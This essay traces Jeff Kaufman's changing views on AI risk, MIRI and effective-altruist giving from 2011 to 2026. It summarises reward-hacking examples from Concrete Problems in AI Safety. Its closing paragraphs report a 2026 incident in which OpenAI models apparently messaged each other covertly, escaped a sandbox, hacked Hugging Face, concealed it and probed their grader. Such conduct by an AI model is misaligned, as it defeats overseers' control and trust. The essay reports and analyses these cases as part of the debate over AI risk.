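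Kaufman's claim depends on what each donor would otherwise have done. The careers charity 80,000 Hours tried to estimate this for a small group of people it had advised. In *Update: how many extra donations have we caused?*, it attributed $112,060 of the $235,500 the group gave in 2014, or about 48 per cent, to its influence. The charity had an interest in a high figure, and most of these donors were not giving to AI risk. The estimate makes it plausible that the movement created a lot of new giving, but it cannot show where MIRI's money came from.

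Kaufman's argument gives people who care about poverty a reason not to turn others away from effective altruism. It is a weaker answer to his imagined critic's other demand, that the movement cut its ties with AI-risk advocates. Answering that would require a comparison with a movement that had cut them. The 2014 survey suggests that a split could have reduced support for poverty charities. In that survey, 31 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, the site that MIRI's supporters had built up. Among people who reached the survey through LessWrong, about 66 per cent supported work on poverty and 46 per cent supported work on existential risk. But a survey of members leaves out anyone who never joined because the talk of AI risk put them off.

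### Kaufman's own donations

Kaufman and Wise gave none of their own money directly to MIRI. Kaufman's *Donations* lists their gifts by date. From 2014 to 2016, they split their giving almost equally between poverty charities and building the movement.

| Year | Poverty charities | Movement building | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $68,456 to GiveWell's top charities | $60,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism | 50% |
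| 2015 | $84,152 to the Against Malaria Foundation | $84,152 to the Centre for Effective Altruism | 54% |
| 2016 | About $80,100, nearly all to the Against Malaria Foundation | $80,100 to the EA Giving Group Fund | 49% |

He explained the split in *2014 Donations* (2014). He thought a larger movement could do a lot of good, but it could not "simply focus on growing itself", so he also wanted to fund organisations that were helping people now. He did not mention MIRI or existential risk.

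Kaufman mentioned MIRI in a footnote to *Giving vs Doing* (November 2015). In the post, he welcomed the movement's shift from donating towards direct work, because projects that lacked only money were becoming harder to find. He saw one drawback, which was that it is easy to compare donations but hard to tell whether someone has chosen a good career. To illustrate the danger, he quoted Matthews's line about computer science majors. He did not think this had happened, because MIRI wanted researchers with much more mathematical skill than most of the people it appealed to. But he agreed with the general worry, because people who decide that their own work is the best way to help have a conflict of interest, which is smaller when they earn money and pay someone else to do the work.

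By 2016 Kaufman was less sure how to choose among the groups that built up the effective altruism movement. In *Poorly Organized Thoughts on Funding* (2016), he considered paying promising individuals a full salary to do whatever they thought most important, or giving people bonuses of about $250 for good work. He named the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Effective Altruism Foundation and .impact as possible recipients, but these were examples of groups that promoted effective altruism, so MIRI's absence means little. He also called the quality of the people involved one of the stronger available signs that an organisation would succeed. MIRI's donors relied on their opinion of its staff too, though Kaufman believed that movement building at least gave some feedback later.

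He returned to feedback that December, in *More Meta Funding Thoughts* (2016). He feared that groups promoting effective altruism could get money for any plausible plan, with nobody checking the results, and that this would attract frauds and "good storytellers". He said again that he doubted people could make progress without good feedback loops. He thought a funder who keeps asking questions provides a minimal loop, which isn't enough but usually improves the work. He had tried to organise such checks with other donors and found it was more work than he was willing to do.

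One alternative was to give almost everything to the Against Malaria Foundation. Another was the EA Giving Group Fund, which Nick Beckstead ran with an anonymous donor. The two met every three weeks to choose grants and kept in touch with the organisations they might fund. Beckstead said they supported effective altruist groups and work on global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced AI". Kaufman quoted this without endorsing it or objecting to it. On 24 December he gave the fund $80,100, half of what he and Wise donated that year. His published list does not record which organisations received the money.

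## From doubt to the 2017 investigation

In June 2016, ten months after Kaufman's talk, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that machine learning systems might cause. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot, which may break a vase because going round it takes longer. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. Its owners cannot check every item it throws away, so it has to learn their wishes from a few corrections. It may try something disastrous while exploring, such as putting a wet mop into a power socket, or carry habits from the office into a factory where they are dangerous. For each problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that researchers could run with existing systems.

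These experiments provide some of the feedback that Kaufman had found missing, because researchers can count the broken vases, change the training and count again. Donors who fund this work still take the risk that future systems won't resemble present ones. The risk for MIRI's donors in 2015 was that its researchers had picked the wrong theorems.

The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* calls the paper a landmark and says the subject became more mainstream in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2010 and 2012, was by then running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He made AI risk one of its priorities, and in September 2016 he said publicly that he had changed his mind about how important the risk was. Open Philanthropy still called it "a challenging cause" in which a donor could easily do harm. Efforts to publicise the risk had already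 contributed to crude media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation.

Open Philanthropy also granted MIRI $500,000 that September, but stated strong reservations about its research. The grant was therefore better evidence that Karnofsky now took AI risk seriously than that MIRI was reducing it. Kaufman read the explanation of the grant in 2017. He found it reasonable and was not optimistic about MIRI's approach after reading it.

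### Kaufman's reason for investigating

Kaufman also changed jobs at the same time. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* (January 2017), he wrote that he had donated over half a million dollars while at Google, but could now do something more valuable by helping to build a mobile money system in a low-income country. The new job paid about half as much. In *Rejoining Google* (2017), he recalled planning to give away 30 per cent of his income instead of 50, or about $50,000 a year instead of $150,000. By June he was again considering what to work on, and AI risk was one possibility.

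He gave his reason in *Looking into AI Risk*, posted on 26 June. Many people he respected had recently come to think that AI risk was the best thing for effective altruists to work on. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, ranked it first among global problems after weighing scale, neglectedness and solvability. But none of Kaufman's many friends in machine learning thought the problem was worth working on yet. He called this level of disagreement "very strange, and kind of worrying". As a programmer who was close to both groups and had some free time, he thought he was in a good position to find out why they disagreed.

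He thought the investigation could be useful whatever he concluded. If he still thought AI risk was a poor choice, he might convince other effective altruists, and the people 80,000 Hours was sending into the field could do something else. If he changed his mind, he might convince some of his friends in machine learning, and he would consider working on the problem himself. He admitted that he might not get to the root of the disagreement, or might not persuade anyone else.

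Apart from a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, everything on Kaufman's first reading list came from people who wanted more work on AI risk, and he asked readers for essays by machine learning experts who disagreed. Ceglowski's talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), begins with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could work out that the test was safe because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody had comparable laws for superintelligence, so Kaufman had to rely on interviews and his own judgement of the people he spoke to.

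### The questions of 2015 and 2017

A week later Kaufman decided to spend about a month on the project and applied for a grant. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, posted on 3 July 2017, he listed five questions that might explain the disagreement. He revisited them on 10 July in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, after a little over a week of work.

| Question on 3 July 2017 | Did he raise it in 2015? | His view on 10 July 2017 |
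|---|---|---|
| Could existing methods produce AGI with simple extensions and much more scale? | Yes, when he asked what route AI progress would take | A main source of disagreement |
| Is it worth solving problems that are probably not the right ones? | In part, when he asked about progress without feedback | Still open |
| Does the work need a strong theory, or is an engineer's understanding enough? | In part, also under feedback | A main source of disagreement |
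| Will companies solve the problem because they want AI that does what they intend? | No | The wrong way to think about it |
| Will machine learning researchers take the risk seriously as AGI gets closer? | No | Not a cause of disagreement |

Kaufman left out one question from 2015, whether it matters morally to bring additional people into existence, and did not explain why. The question would have helped little with this dispute. His friends in machine learning thought that nobody could yet do useful work to prevent extinction, and someone can hold that view whatever value they place on future lives.

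In 2015 Kaufman had asked how well people could make progress without feedback. By 10 July he was asking more specifically whether researchers could develop a theory now and apply it only much later, or had to keep testing their ideas in real systems. He thought this was the main reason machine learning researchers distrusted work like MIRI's. MIRI's supporters in turn doubted the experimental work, because they did not think observing a system behave well was enough to trust it without a proof.

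He also noticed that effective altruists were more comfortable backing research that would probably be useless but would be very valuable if it proved relevant. He had in mind chances of around 15 per cent, much higher than the minute probabilities that Karnofsky and Matthews had objected to. At those odds, a donor can reasonably fund research that will probably fail. Kaufman's earlier doubt was about how anyone would know that the chance was 15 per cent and not, say, a hundredth of that.

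Kaufman had asked whether companies' ordinary wish for products that work would take care of safety. Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, persuaded him to drop this question. He argued that research on safety and transparency is somewhat useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies tend to do too little of it. He also said that there were more promising directions than researchers, and that researchers' interests heavily influenced which ones got explored. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems and that people could pursue it like any other machine learning research.

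### Did his earlier doubts lead to the project?

Kaufman's doubts influenced his starting point. One of the two outcomes he described in June was that he would "still think AI risk is not a valuable place to be working". In March 2018, he wrote in *Thoughts on Existential Risk* that the lack of feedback had been his main concern since he first thought about existential risk. In 2015, he had advised altruists to ask people who disagreed with them "what am I missing?", and the project was a long attempt to do that.

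Kaufman's doubts do not explain why he began the investigation when he did, since he had expressed them in 2011 and 2015 without starting one. Neither of his opening posts mentions the 2015 talk or his criticism of MIRI, or uses the word "feedback". The reasons he gave were recent, or at least newly urgent. Two groups he trusted disagreed, and he needed to decide what to work on.

Kaufman's doubts may even have delayed his investigation. In the project's conclusion, posted in September 2017, he wrote that MIRI's was the only technical approach he had seen anyone set out before he started, though he added that he had not been following the subject closely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been available for a year by then. He may not have kept up with the field because he thought its researchers could not tell whether they were making progress, which would explain why he still judged the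 whole field by MIRI.

### What the interviews found

Kaufman thanked fifteen people by name and several others who spoke anonymously. Those he named included Amodei, two of the five people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him, and Carl Shulman, whose 2013 telephone discussion Kaufman had transcribed. He let everyone he interviewed decide whether to publish the conversation, even after he had written it up. One researcher went through many revisions with him and then decided against publishing, so readers cannot check everything that informed Kaufman's conclusions.

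He found three main positions. Most machine learning researchers thought AGI was too far away for anyone to work usefully on its dangers. Others, including many who worked on AGI, wanted to make current systems safer, either because AGI might resemble them or because the lessons would carry over. MIRI and a fair number of effective altruists wanted to build a theory of intelligence and decision-making first.

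Kaufman guessed that the first two groups differed mainly over how far away AGI was. After discussing the idea with researchers, he reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that he had been wrong. He also asked why descriptions of an AI catastrophe were so much less realistic than those of nuclear war or bioterrorism. Wei Dai and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, and Dai told LessWrong readers about the exchange in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* (2017).

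The researchers who knew of MIRI's theoretical work were mostly negative about it. Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, told Kaufman that people worried about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but untested in the world. Littman argued that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. Kaufman had said something similar in 2015, but Littman's argument goes further. Being unable to measure progress makes progress unlikely only if most untested ideas fail, which Kaufman had said of charities in 2011.

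Kaufman gave the case for MIRI in the words of Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. People may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough, and even a small design mistake could then be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they should work out that account first. A better understanding is supposed to protect against problems that nobody has thought of, so the argument does not depend on predicting any particular failure.

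If Dewey's premises are right, waiting for feedback from a very capable system could be fatal. But they do not show that a small group of theorists can produce the necessary understanding in time, or that designers will use it. Kaufman doubted that theory could advance an engineering field except by consolidating what people already knew. He based this mostly on his experience with academic computer science papers, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. One apparent counterexample is Alan Turing, who described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. But this single case gives a donor no way to predict which theories will be useful.

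MIRI's reputation was a further problem. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Kaufman described a researcher whose dislike of Yudkowsky extended to effective altruism as a whole. The researcher pointed to a 2003 recruiting page that says a doctorate in AI might be "negatively useful". Kaufman at first took the page for a parody. He wrote to Yudkowsky, who treated it much as a scientist would an old paper whose conclusions had not held up well. Kaufman asked his readers whether the page should count in judging MIRI in 2017, and left the question open. Yudkowsky wrote the page at 24, so it is weak evidence about MIRI's research fourteen years later. Kaufman, though, found the page much easier to evaluate than the recent work.

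He was more worried about what such reactions could do to the field. Open Philanthropy had studied cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and Kaufman concluded from its notes that heavy publicity before any scientific success had turned scientists in neighbouring fields against both subjects. Both then lacked people who could do the technical work. He thought the same thing was close to happening to AI risk, and that safety research would do better as part of machine learning.

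### The result

By 18 July Kaufman felt he was learning less from each week of work. He withdrew his grant application after reaching the telephone interview. He also found that he did not enjoy working on such questions mostly alone. He did not write his conclusion until September, after returning to Google.

Kaufman was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but he hadn't ruled it out either. Well-qualified researchers confidently asserted things that others thought absurd, and he believed that settling their disagreements would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had. He thought AGI was still far off, both in time and in the technical work required.

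This made him doubt how much safety research was worth doing immediately. Early results can make later ones possible, but researchers who wait will have better tools and be less likely to spend years on something that turns out not to apply. He leaned towards waiting, but thought some people should work on safety, partly because there might be little warning before systems became extremely capable.

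For the time being, Kaufman saw most of the value in building a field, with trained researchers and an accepted academic path, that would be ready when the work became urgent. He favoured slow, steady growth. Little would be sacrificed, because making current systems safer was usually good machine learning research as well. Open Philanthropy had justified its own funding similarly, saying that long-term support can help a field grow even if its early work does not prove essential. A funder can observe whether a field is growing, so this aim partly avoids Kaufman's objection about feedback, though it is still just as hard to observe whether the field will eventually prevent a catastrophe.

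### His later judgements

The project did not remove Kaufman's main doubt, which was about making progress without good feedback. In March 2018, he accepted that future people matter and that there could be far more of them than there are people alive. But he still described himself as much more sceptical than most effective altruists about making progress without such feedback, and thought this was the weakest part of the case for work on existential risk. He could have deferred to the movement as it shifted towards existential risk, but wrote that this was "not how I work, and it's not really EA".

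He had been unhappy with his giving since at least 2016, because choosing well took research he had no time to do. He thought that if he could not resolve this during 2018, he might stop giving to GiveWell's top charities and instead put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor choose the recipients later.

In 2022 Kaufman left Google again, this time to work on detecting new epidemics. He explained that people in several major areas of existential risk work could now tell whether they were making good progress. He dropped his doubt about those areas because the available projects had changed, but this was not an endorsement of the theoretical research he had criticised in 2015. He wrote little about AI during these years, and his index of posts on AI risk has no entries between September 2017 and November 2024.

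In 2017 he had thought AGI was far off, but by December 2026 he thought "we may have very little time left to influence the future". In *Why I'm Scared About AI* (2026), he writes that AI companies are rushing to build machines smarter than all of humanity together without knowing how to control them. He compares the companies to people who have strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane and are accelerating towards the edge of a canyon. He thinks they might finish it in time, but he wants them to brake.

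His evidence includes the attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's models exchanged messages through a package repository, escaped an environment that was meant to have no internet access, hacked into Hugging Face and then tried to conceal what they had done. Kaufman did not think the damage itself was serious, but he was alarmed by what the attacks revealed about the models' alignment and by developers not watching closely enough to notice. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher Kaufman had consulted in 2017, wrote in *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* (October 2026) that the models were trying to find out how the grader in their evaluation worked. If so, they were probably not planning to seize power, but this is still a clear case of capable systems pursuing a goal in ways their developers had tried to prevent.

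The attacks also bear on the question about companies that Kaufman dropped in 2017. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its models contained, and its precautions still failed. The incident is more limited as evidence about his older doubts. It makes the danger much easier to believe in, but his objection in 2015 was that nobody could tell whether the work against it was helping. The attacks are also no evidence either way about the theorems MIRI was trying to prove then.
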